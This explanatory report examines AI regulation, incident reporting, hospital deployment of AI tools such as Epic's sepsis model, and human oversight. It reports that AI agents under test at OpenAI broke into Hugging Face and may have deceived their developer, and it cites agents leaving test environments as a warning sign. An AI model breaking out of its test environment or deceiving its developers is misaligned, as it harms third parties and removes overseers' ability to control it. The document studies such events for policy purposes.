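There is more evidence about the effects of publication requirements than about those of other requirements. The 18 audit reports in New York exist because of Local Law 144. In Europe, more than 30 model companies still had not published a summary of their training material a year after the EU AI Act began requiring one. Some may not have broken the law, because the Act gives models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

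Developers' safety frameworks are harder to attribute to regulation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs well before California's SB 53 took effect, so the existence of these frameworks in 2026 isn't evidence that the law worked. Changes in their content would be better evidence. SaferAI graded the frameworks in 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and grading the same companies again on the same criteria would show whether the frameworks had improved. However, any improvement could be due more to the summer's break-ins or the EU's code than to SB 53.

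Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, imposed under privacy law, is the best example of a regulator changing what an AI company did. The data protection authority made a specific demand, kept the ban in place until OpenAI met it, and could check the result by opening the website.

Evidence that the AI Act and SB 53 have changed practice is weaker. The European Commission describes its talks with providers as a way to improve how they manage risk, but gives no example of a company that changed a test or a protection as a result. The code's requirement for independent evaluators might be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic let outside researchers in during autumn 2026. But the companies were also under public pressure and had promised each other to do it, and nobody has worked out how much each of these mattered. The November follow-up questions could help, because they are directly about what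 the companies changed.

None of this evidence measures harm. For Local Law 144, researchers would need to compare the prospects of different groups of applicants before and after July 2023, both at employers in the city and at similar employers elsewhere. For the hospital, they would need to count the wrong doses that reach patients. Laws on the most capable models aim to prevent disasters that are rare or have never happened, so researchers would learn little for decades by counting disasters. They would have to study warning signs instead, such as how often an agent leaves its test environment and how quickly its developer notices.

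### Cost and speed

Critics say such laws impose too great a burden for what they achieve. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and that the July amendment postponed the problem without fixing it. The EU's legislators partly agree, writing in the amendment that late standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

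When the Commission first proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that the provider of a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked. Together, that is about 5% to 9% of the system's value. The user would pay a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year for human oversight. Actual costs could be much higher, because the Commission was forecasting the costs of its own proposal and the law later changed a good deal. A company unsure which standard it must meet may also pay lawyers to prepare for several possibilities.

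Cost is a stronger objection to the rules for high-risk systems, which apply to many small companies, than to the rules for the largest models. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which already wrote frameworks and ran tests. The EU's amendment reduces some duties and fines for smaller firms. But postponing a duty saves money at the expense of whatever protection it would have provided, and without figures on harm, neither side can show whether the savings justified the lost protection.

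The other common objection is that technology changes faster than law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations. The training thresholds may also become outdated quickly, since a newer model can be just as dangerous after less training. The Act's drafters also seem not to have expected that a model could cause damage outside the company while it was still being tested.

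Legislators can limit this problem by setting the duty in law and leaving the method to a document that is easier to revise, as the EU did with its code of practice. The drawback, as with the "general duty" in workplace safety, is that the regulator then needs better information about what companies do. Technical detail can also take longer to write than the law itself. The EU's Act was in force by August 2024, but its first harmonised standard came more than two years later.

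## Who watches AI systems once they are in use?

No single body watches AI systems in use. *Post-deployment monitoring* means collecting evidence of how a system behaves and what harm it does, in order to correct faults. A developer can see what people ask its model and what the model produces, and a deployer can see some of the consequences. Public bodies rely mostly on the news and on reports from developers and deployers. American regulators already run compulsory reporting schemes for medical devices and automated cars. These schemes have led to recalls and penalties, but they have also received late, incomplete and misleading reports. Newer duties that cover AI more generally are narrow and worked badly in their first serious test.

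### From an event to a change

Suppose the hospital's prescribing assistant drafts a prescription for ten times the right dose for a child, and a tired doctor approves it. Five things have to happen before anyone can use this error to protect other children. Someone has to notice that the child was harmed, and someone has to recognise that the assistant contributed. The hospital has to report the event to an outside body, and an investigator has to find the cause. Then the hospital, the AI company or a regulator has to change something.

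The chain can break at any of these points. The child may recover, and the staff may put the symptoms down to the illness. Automated monitoring helps, but it misses many incidents even in purely technical settings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

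Staff who notice the overdose may blame the doctor, whose name is on the order. No single organisation has all the evidence that would point to the assistant. The hospital knows what happened to the child, but the AI company may hold the only copy of the text that the model received. A hospital that suspects the assistant may still not report it, because reporting takes time, invites blame and often isn't compulsory.

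An investigator then has to reconstruct what the assistant did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says this requires activity logs, system details and information about the tools the assistant used. If the hospital saved only the final order, nobody can tell whether the model miscalculated the dose or received the child's weight in the wrong unit. A correct finding also achieves little if it goes to a body with no power over the hospital or the AI company.

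These losses multiply. Suppose people notice half of all harmful events, attribute half of those to AI and report one in five of the rest:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05

If people notice 500 out of 1,000 events, connect 250 of those with AI and report 50, the register holds 5% of the events. These fractions are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Even if everyone obeyed a law requiring them to report each event they recognised as involving AI, the register would hold only 25%, because people would not have noticed the other 750 or connected them with AI. If hospitals became twice as willing to report, the number of registered events would double with no change in the number of injured children. A rising count of AI incidents is therefore weak evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous.

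A register that receives only 5% of events can still reveal a common fault. If each event has an independent 5% chance of reaching the register, the chance that at least one of *n* events gets there is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% after 10 events and 95% after 59. Fifty-nine overdoses would be far too many before a first warning, and the real number could be higher, because events with the same cause may all go unnoticed for the same reason.

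### Who has to report what

The main reporting channels differ in what triggers a report, and in who can read it afterwards.

| Channel | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | News coverage or a volunteer's submission | None | The organisation running the database | Open |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | No routine publication |
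| EU AI Act, most advanced models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | No routine publication |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| Developers' misuse reports | The developer's own choice | None | The public | Whatever the developer publishes |
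| US medical devices | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | Usually 30 days for manufacturers | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Searchable database |
| US automated vehicles | A crash of a certain severity with the automated system on in the previous 30 seconds | One day at first; five days under the 2025 rules | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Data files, with some details withheld |

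The public databases have the widest scope. Most AI incident reporting comes from voluntary initiatives like these, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. The AI Incidents Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), scans reputable news media and counts only harm that has occurred, so it could leave out a near miss that the AI Incident Database includes.

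Researchers have used these collections to find recurring kinds of harm and to compare them with the risks that developers expected. The collections are much less useful for finding causes, because they lack the logs and system details investigators need. They also depend on what journalists find interesting, so a chatbot that insults a celebrity is likely to get an entry, while one child's overdose probably won't unless the family goes to the press.

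Developers have the details that journalists lack. In a March 2025 report, Anthropic described people using its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malicious software and networks of fake political accounts. But developers choose which cases to publish, and Strauss and colleagues complain that such disclosures deal almost entirely with malicious users and ignore harm from ordinary commercial use. These reports would also leave out the case of an honest doctor to whom an AI system suggests the wrong dose, because the doctor has not misused the system.

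### The first test of the new duties

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California had required developers to report critical safety incidents since January. Yet in August a state official told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

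*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why a developer may not have to report an incident under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. This deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

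The agents may well have deceived OpenAI, and the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena call the question unsettled, but they object to the whole approach because a developer must establish how dangerous an event was before it has to report it, even though the report is meant to help find that out. New York and Illinois copied the definition.

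Even if the event had been reportable, the state would not have learned much from the report. Under the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena would also want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the break-in and whether there had been earlier warnings. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, concludes that California still has to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

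SB 53's reporting threshold excluded an event that both California's attorney general and the European Commission went on to investigate. A lower threshold might bring a small state office more trivial reports than it could handle, and a spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local, which published Pho's article, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for ordinary security faults, but a form this short takes a developer very little effort to complete. OpenAI itself asked California in August to extend the law to models in training or testing that could get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

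The state had no report to follow up on, so the first outside investigation took place on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI limited the researchers to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity weeks before that period began. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

European officials learned about the break-ins mostly through informal contact. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission before the news became public, Commission officials said, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office was also in touch with OpenAI about "RubyGems", an incident discovered later, but had received no formal report, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The AI Act does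 not make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in qualified but that future incidents may not.

Informal calls can be faster than forms, but they let the company decide what to mention, and the Commission learned of some cases only from the press. They also don't create a record that anyone can search for patterns.

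The child's overdose would fit the EU's definition for high-risk systems, which covers serious harm to a person's health. But this may not matter to the hospital until the postponed duties on such systems take effect. A tenfold dose that a pharmacist catches in time would not count, because the definition excludes near misses.

### Crash reports and the Cruise case

Since June 2021, NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, has required companies with automated vehicles to report crashes. The rule covers both driverless cars and systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. A company must report a crash if it was serious enough and the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Nobody has to decide whether the software was at fault, a step at which many other AI incidents go unreported.

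The best-known test of the rule came on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but its first two written reports left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, also met Cruise the day after the crash. The department later said the company had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that Cruise staff had planned to play the video without explaining what it showed, and that a poor internet connection may have kept officials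 from seeing it properly.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. In a separate criminal case that year, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

The crash did eventually lead to a change in the software, even though Cruise withheld the most important fact. This was possible because a video existed, more than one agency was asking questions, and one of them could take the cars off the road. If NHTSA had had only Cruise's written report, its account of the crash would have been on time but misleading. A regulator that receives an SB 53 report is closer to that position. In the Hugging Face case, the victim could at least detect the intrusion, and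 it disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI did. But a child's parents would have no way of knowing that software had drafted the order.

NHTSA has also used the reports to find patterns. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into Tesla's driver assistance software after four reported crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. But in August 2025 it opened another inquiry because many of Tesla's reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

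The crash data also do not give a crash rate on their own, because companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically may look less safe than one that waits for customers to complain.

### Medical devices

Medical devices have a much older reporting system, which requires a judgement about the cause. In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals also have reporting duties.

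In 2024 Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 such reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108, about a quarter, might involve the AI. Another 148, about a third, contained too little information to tell, even though the events they described had already passed the first three steps of the chain.

Boris Babic and colleagues examined reports of problems with roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised from 2010 to 2023. A few products accounted for most of the reports. The data do not show whether the other products were safer or their users did not recognise or report problems. They concluded that the existing reporting system was not good enough to assess the safety of AI devices. One reason is that its forms are suited to reporting broken parts, whereas an AI device can become less accurate because the patients have changed.

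Some reports also arrive late. Alexander Everhart and colleagues (2025) studied more than four million manufacturers' reports on medical devices of all kinds and found that about 71% reached the FDA within the 30-day limit, while about 9% took more than 180 days. The study has no findings specific to AI, but manufacturers of AI devices use the same reporting system.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

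Most AI reporting schemes cover only events that caused harm. In aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can also report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), which proposes a similar system for AI in finance, says they can report without fear of discipline except in cases of gross negligence. But the protection also excludes crimes and accidents, and a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally must file a report within ten days to avoid a penalty.

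Near misses are far more common than crashes, so an airline can learn about a confusing runway sign before anyone dies. Aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much this scheme contributed to aviation's safety record. But it has received more than two million reports, so it clearly gets people to volunteer information against their own interest.

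AI lacks several of the conditions that make incident reporting work in aviation. NASA, which collects the aviation reports, removes the names and has no power to punish anyone, and the regulator is a separate body. California's AI reporting portal accepts confidential reports from developers and the public, but the state can pass them to other agencies. The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool lets people stay anonymous, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). However, the AI Office also enforces the Act, and the tool is for suspected violations by someone else. A doctor who approved a bad draft or an engineer who misconfigured a test has no comparable way to report their own mistake.

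The incentive to report is missing too. Pilots value immunity because it protects their licences. Most people who build AI systems have no licence, and they fear dismissal or a lawsuit, which a regulator's promise would not prevent. People in aviation also broadly agree on what a near miss is, such as two aircraft passing too close. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI, and people still disagree about whether a near miss counts as an incident.

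Hospitals could start with a narrow definition of a near miss. For example, when a pharmacist corrects a dose drafted by the AI assistant by more than a factor of two, the software could record the correction without asking anyone to assign blame. Hospitals using the same assistant could then pool their records.

### Letting outsiders read the logs

All these schemes depend on somebody deciding that an event is worth reporting. To avoid this, Strauss and colleagues, whose count of research papers found little on AI in use, propose that developers give outsiders continuing access to usage data. For high-risk uses, a company would provide three streams of data. The first would contain event logs, with privacy protections. The second would contain *traces*, which record the steps a system took between a request and its answer. The third would list the model's version, training methods and known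 limitations, so that a researcher could connect a change in behaviour with a change in the model.

Access to the data would be tiered. Academics with verified identities would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Strauss and colleagues argue that the technology is nearly ready, because companies already collect this data to run their products and the common monitoring tools store it in similar formats.

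Privacy is the most obvious objection, especially when the logs contain medical records. Removing names is often not enough, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that had supposedly been made safe. Strauss and colleagues therefore want the event logs to satisfy *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on what a release can reveal about any one person. A method M meets the limit if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's records, and any set of results S:

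P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the less any one person's records can affect the result. If each patient adds at most one to a count, such as the number of wrong doses, a company can publish the count after adding random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε. At a strict ε of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14. A researcher could still detect a fault that produced 5,000 wrong doses, but not one that produced five. The noise that protects patients therefore also hides the rare, severe errors that a safety investigator most wants to find. This is a good argument for the higher tiers, in which a few auditors could see the original records under strict rules.

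Liability explains much of the companies' reluctance. Detailed logs could show bias, leaks of private data or manipulation, and an injured person's lawyer could use them in court. Strauss and colleagues propose a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for companies that share data and researchers who study it. Their model is the American rule on suspicious transactions, which requires banks to report possible crimes, penalises them if they don't, and protects them from civil claims over reports made in good faith. A safe harbour for AI would need similarly narrow limits. It could reasonably protect a company from being sued for sharing a log, but a family should still be able to sue over an overdose that the log reveals.

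Companies also worry about trade secrets, since traces can reveal the instructions they give the model and details of their customers' business. Confidentiality agreements reduce that risk, but they also let a company argue over what an auditor may publish, as happened in the negotiations over embedded evaluators. A fair compromise would let companies withhold technical designs but not findings about harm, though someone independent would have to settle disputes.

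Even full access to a developer's logs would not show whether the hospital's assistant harms patients. Strauss and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy, covered people using the company's own app but not businesses that build on its models. The hospital is one of those businesses. If the logs did include it, they would still end with the drafted order. Someone would have to link each draft to the order the doctor approved and to what happened to the child, and only the hospital has those records.

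## What can the organisation that uses an AI system control?

A deployer usually can't retrain the model it rents, but it decides whether to use the AI system, which data and tools the system can access, and who can turn it off. It also sees how the system affects people, which the developer mostly does not. The best evidence on these controls comes from medicine, and most of it concerns testing a tool on a hospital's own patients. Such tests have found serious faults that did not show up in the supplier's figures, but they require data and staff that many hospitals lack.

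### Whether to use AI, and on what terms

Before buying the prescribing assistant, the hospital could work out which errors its doctors make now and whether something simpler would prevent them. If most wrong doses for children come from missing body weights, ordering software that rejects any order without a weight may be cheaper and more reliable than a language model.

Some hospitals may never make this decision explicitly. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Predictive AI gives each patient a score or category, such as a risk of returning to hospital, so the figures don't cover assistants that draft text. Among the hospitals using it, 80% got at least some of it from the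 company that supplied their records software. Among customers of the largest such company, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Those customers may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that many hospitals adopt whatever comes with software they already own.

A hospital has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. It could ask for notice of every update, logs after an incident, and the right to test the product and publish the results.

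Contracts will soon matter more for hospitals in the United States. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes a federal rule that required makers of certified health records software to disclose each predictive tool's intended and unintended uses, and its training and test data. From 28 December 2026, a new rule removes these disclosure requirements, along with a duty to manage the tools' risks. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their agreements, because many of the capabilities the earlier rule guaranteed will now depend on contracts.

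### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it.

Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

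In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The AUC was only 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

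The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the patients with sepsis, it flagged just 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains the gap between the two AUCs in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing records to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could therefore do well by flagging cases that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team removed scores that came after clinicians had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

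Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals could adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, all of which had made the adjustment. It performed better than the original in all four, but the results varied widely.

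| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases that began before a reliable score was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

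False alarms remained a problem everywhere. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alerts for every true one when it counted each score separately, even though the AUC for whole hospital stays was a respectable 0.86. A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but this does not make the alerts more accurate.

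The Epic case is good evidence that local testing finds faults, and the better second version shows that a supplier can correct some of them. There is less evidence that patients benefited. The 2026 study was not designed to test whether the model reduced deaths or improved other outcomes, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

### Hazards that only the deployer can see

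The last column of the table shows a hazard whose size depends on the hospital. During a patient's first hour, the second version gives reliable scores only if a blood count is available. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood, so 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases began before the model could help, compared with 10% of Emory's. Epic can warn its customers about this limitation, but only the hospital can find out how many of its patients are affected.

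Patients also differ between hospitals. The second version worked better where more people arrived with sepsis already developing, and less well in specialist hospitals with sicker patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on how to evaluate medical AI, attributes most failures of predictive performance in health care to differences between the population a tool is tested on and the one it serves.

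The hospital using the prescribing assistant could discover that one ward records weights in pounds, or that night staff copy the previous patient's notes to save time. It might also notice that the assistant's drafts leave out a drug that its pharmacy stocks under another name. A developer's test with correctly completed records would not reveal any of these faults. But the hospital would have to look for them, and its staff may have stopped noticing their own shortcuts.

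### How many hospitals test their tools

Chang and colleagues used a survey that asked hospitals whether they had evaluated their predictive AI. The percentages below are shares of the hospitals that use predictive AI.

| What hospitals reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
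| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least a few models after introducing them | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored all or most models after introducing them | Not asked | 58% |

A study by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and others gives lower figures from the same 2023 survey, which McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* as 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. Nong's team probably counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, since the shares for those hospitals are nearly the same. Comparing the 61% with the 82% for 2024 would wrongly suggest a large improvement. The actual change was that hospitals already testing some models began to test more of them.

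Even the higher figures are uncertain. Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and the person answering was typically the chief information officer, who may have wanted the hospital to look careful. A "yes" could mean a thorough study like Michigan's or a quick look at a few dozen records. Another 15% didn't know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had tested for bias. Very few said they had tested nothing, so most of the hospitals that didn't report testing didn't know whether they had done any.

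### Permissions and a gradual start

Once the hospital decides to go ahead, it can limit what the assistant can do. The software could let the assistant read only the record the doctor has open, and save a draft but not send it to the pharmacy. Unlike written instructions, these limits don't depend on the model interpreting and following them correctly.

Permissions matter more for AI agents, which can delete files or send payments, than for a tool that produces a score. Written instructions help, as they did in OpenAI's simulated office work, but simulations don't show how much access firms give their agents in practice or whether anyone supervises them. The hospital surveys don't show this either, because they cover predictive tools. A firm could use its own logs to find the permissions an agent held but never used over a month, and remove them.

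The hospital can then introduce the assistant in stages. At first, pharmacists would compare its drafts with doctors' real orders, without showing the drafts to doctors. Next, one ward would use it with a pharmacist checking every draft, and other wards would follow if the results were good.

The length of the silent stage depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose the assistant gets one dose in 1,000 badly wrong, the errors are independent, and the pharmacists recognise every one. The chance of seeing at least one error in *n* drafts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 drafts. A hospital that produces 1,000 drafts a day would need about three days to reach that number, while one that produces 20 a day would need about five months.

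Hospitals may be tempted to expand their use of an AI system faster than they can review the results. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, calls this "learning lag", which occurs when an organisation's activity produces surprises faster than the organisation can analyse them. He developed the idea from the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in 2018.

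### Updates, fallback and switching off

A test result applies to the version the hospital tested. An AI company can change a rented model without the hospital doing anything, which would leave the hospital relying on an outdated test, as Shell did at Moerdijk. *Change control* means nobody puts a new version into use until someone has checked it. The hospital could keep a few hundred past cases with known correct doses, run each update on them and investigate every answer that changed.

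Epic's update shows why this is necessary even when the new version is better. The 2021 study used an alert threshold of 6, while the second version at the same hospital needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases. If staff had installed the update and kept the old threshold, it would no longer have meant the same thing. Refusing all updates is no safer, because the organisations still running the original model are missing a clear improvement.

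The hospital also needs a way to work without the assistant when it fails or the supplier withdraws it, which can be hard to arrange. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the sepsis model silently side by side, but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that cannot suspend a tool for a study may also struggle to suspend it in an emergency. For the prescribing assistant, a fallback would require doctors to regularly write some orders themselves and the pharmacy to keep enough staff to check them. If the hospital has cut those staff because the assistant saves time, it cannot carry out its fallback procedure.

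Somebody on every shift should have the authority to switch the assistant off without asking the supplier or waiting for a meeting. It helps to agree beforehand on the conditions for doing so, such as two dose errors of the same kind within a week. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one group or person accountable for evaluating it, most often a special committee. They compare this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check the bank's models. Several reviewers may well catch more faults, but a committee is poorly suited to stopping a faulty tool in the middle of the night. The survey results don't show who can turn the tools off.

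### What a management standard adds

Two widely known documents cover most of these controls. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for AI. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, keep records, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify that the organisation meets the standard.

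The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance and offers no certification. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting in which people will use the system and what could go wrong there, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers acting on the results. "Manage" includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that does not perform as intended.

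Either document could help a hospital notice something it had forgotten, such as a fallback procedure. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management process, and the standard sets no maximum rate of wrong doses or missed sepsis cases. A hospital could document its risks, hold every review on time and still run a sepsis model with a threshold copied from somewhere else. Macrae warns of "performative production", in which an organisation works to improve narrow public measures that do not reflect safety, and a certificate could easily become one of those measures.

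To show that certification reduces harm, researchers would need the same kind of before-and-after comparison as for New York City's hiring law. A single comparison of certified and uncertified hospitals would not be enough, because hospitals that can afford certification probably also have more pharmacists and better software.

### Small hospitals and shared tests

Every control described here is easier for a large organisation. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in a multi-hospital group used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Small, rural and independent hospitals that used it were less likely to test it locally. McDill quotes Nong, who explains that these hospitals often buy tools "off the shelf" that developers may have designed for very different patients. A small hospital also has fewer cases to test with, as the five-month silent trial shows, and little chance of persuading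 a large supplier to change a standard contract.

One remedy is to make suppliers do more. A supplier can describe its training data once for every customer, and it may be the only one that knows what changed in an update. The American disclosure rule took this approach. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the government to keep it. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that removing it would leave them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The health department expects the new rule, which also drops many requirements unrelated to AI, to save more than $1.5 billion in total. It argues that developers will have more time for what hospitals need. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly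 Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that suppliers of predictive tools still have duties under their contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some products, medical device rules.

Disclosure has limits, however. Epic published an accuracy figure for its first sepsis model, and a hospital that read it would have trusted the model too much.

The alternative is a shared testing service, which could employ the statisticians that a small hospital cannot. The 2026 sepsis study shows how one might work without collecting medical records centrally. Each of the four health systems ran the same analysis on its own patients, and the team pooled only the results. A service could likewise send rural hospitals a ready-made test and combine their results to detect errors too rare for any one hospital to find. All four systems in the study were large, though, and a hospital with no data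 analyst might need someone to come and run the test.

A shared average would still hide differences as wide as those between Michigan and Emory, so each hospital would also need its own result. Disclosure would reveal when a supplier has quietly replaced a model, which a testing service cannot otherwise know, while testing would account for local conditions unknown to the supplier, such as how long a rural laboratory takes to process blood. If a government could afford only one of these remedies, the shared testing service looks like the better choice for finding faults, since independent testing exposed the first Epic model. Disclosure duties cost the public less, and they would tell the service when to test again.

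## Does human oversight make an AI system safer?

Human oversight makes an AI system safer only if the overseer prevents more harm than they cause. People often miss a machine's mistakes, and they sometimes overrule it when it is right. In experiments where the AI was better at the task than the person, the two together did worse on average than the AI alone. Oversight seems to work better when reviewers can easily check for errors and find out whether their decisions were right.

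### Stepping in and looking back

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. It uses "control", much as control theory does, for operational measures that act before or during use to prevent failures. For example, a doctor who approves each draft from an AI prescribing assistant can stop a wrong dose before a child receives it. "Oversight" mostly means governance and review after the event, though it also includes people who watch a system live and call for intervention. A pharmacist who reads last month's orders is too late to stop a wrong dose, but may find a pattern that no single doctor could see.

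Human intervention works only if a person can act before the harm happens, so nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection moment by moment. Reviewing failures afterward works only if someone can find them. Even then, it helps the victim only if the damage is reversible, which is sometimes true of a fraudulent bank payment but not of a drug dose a hospital has already given.

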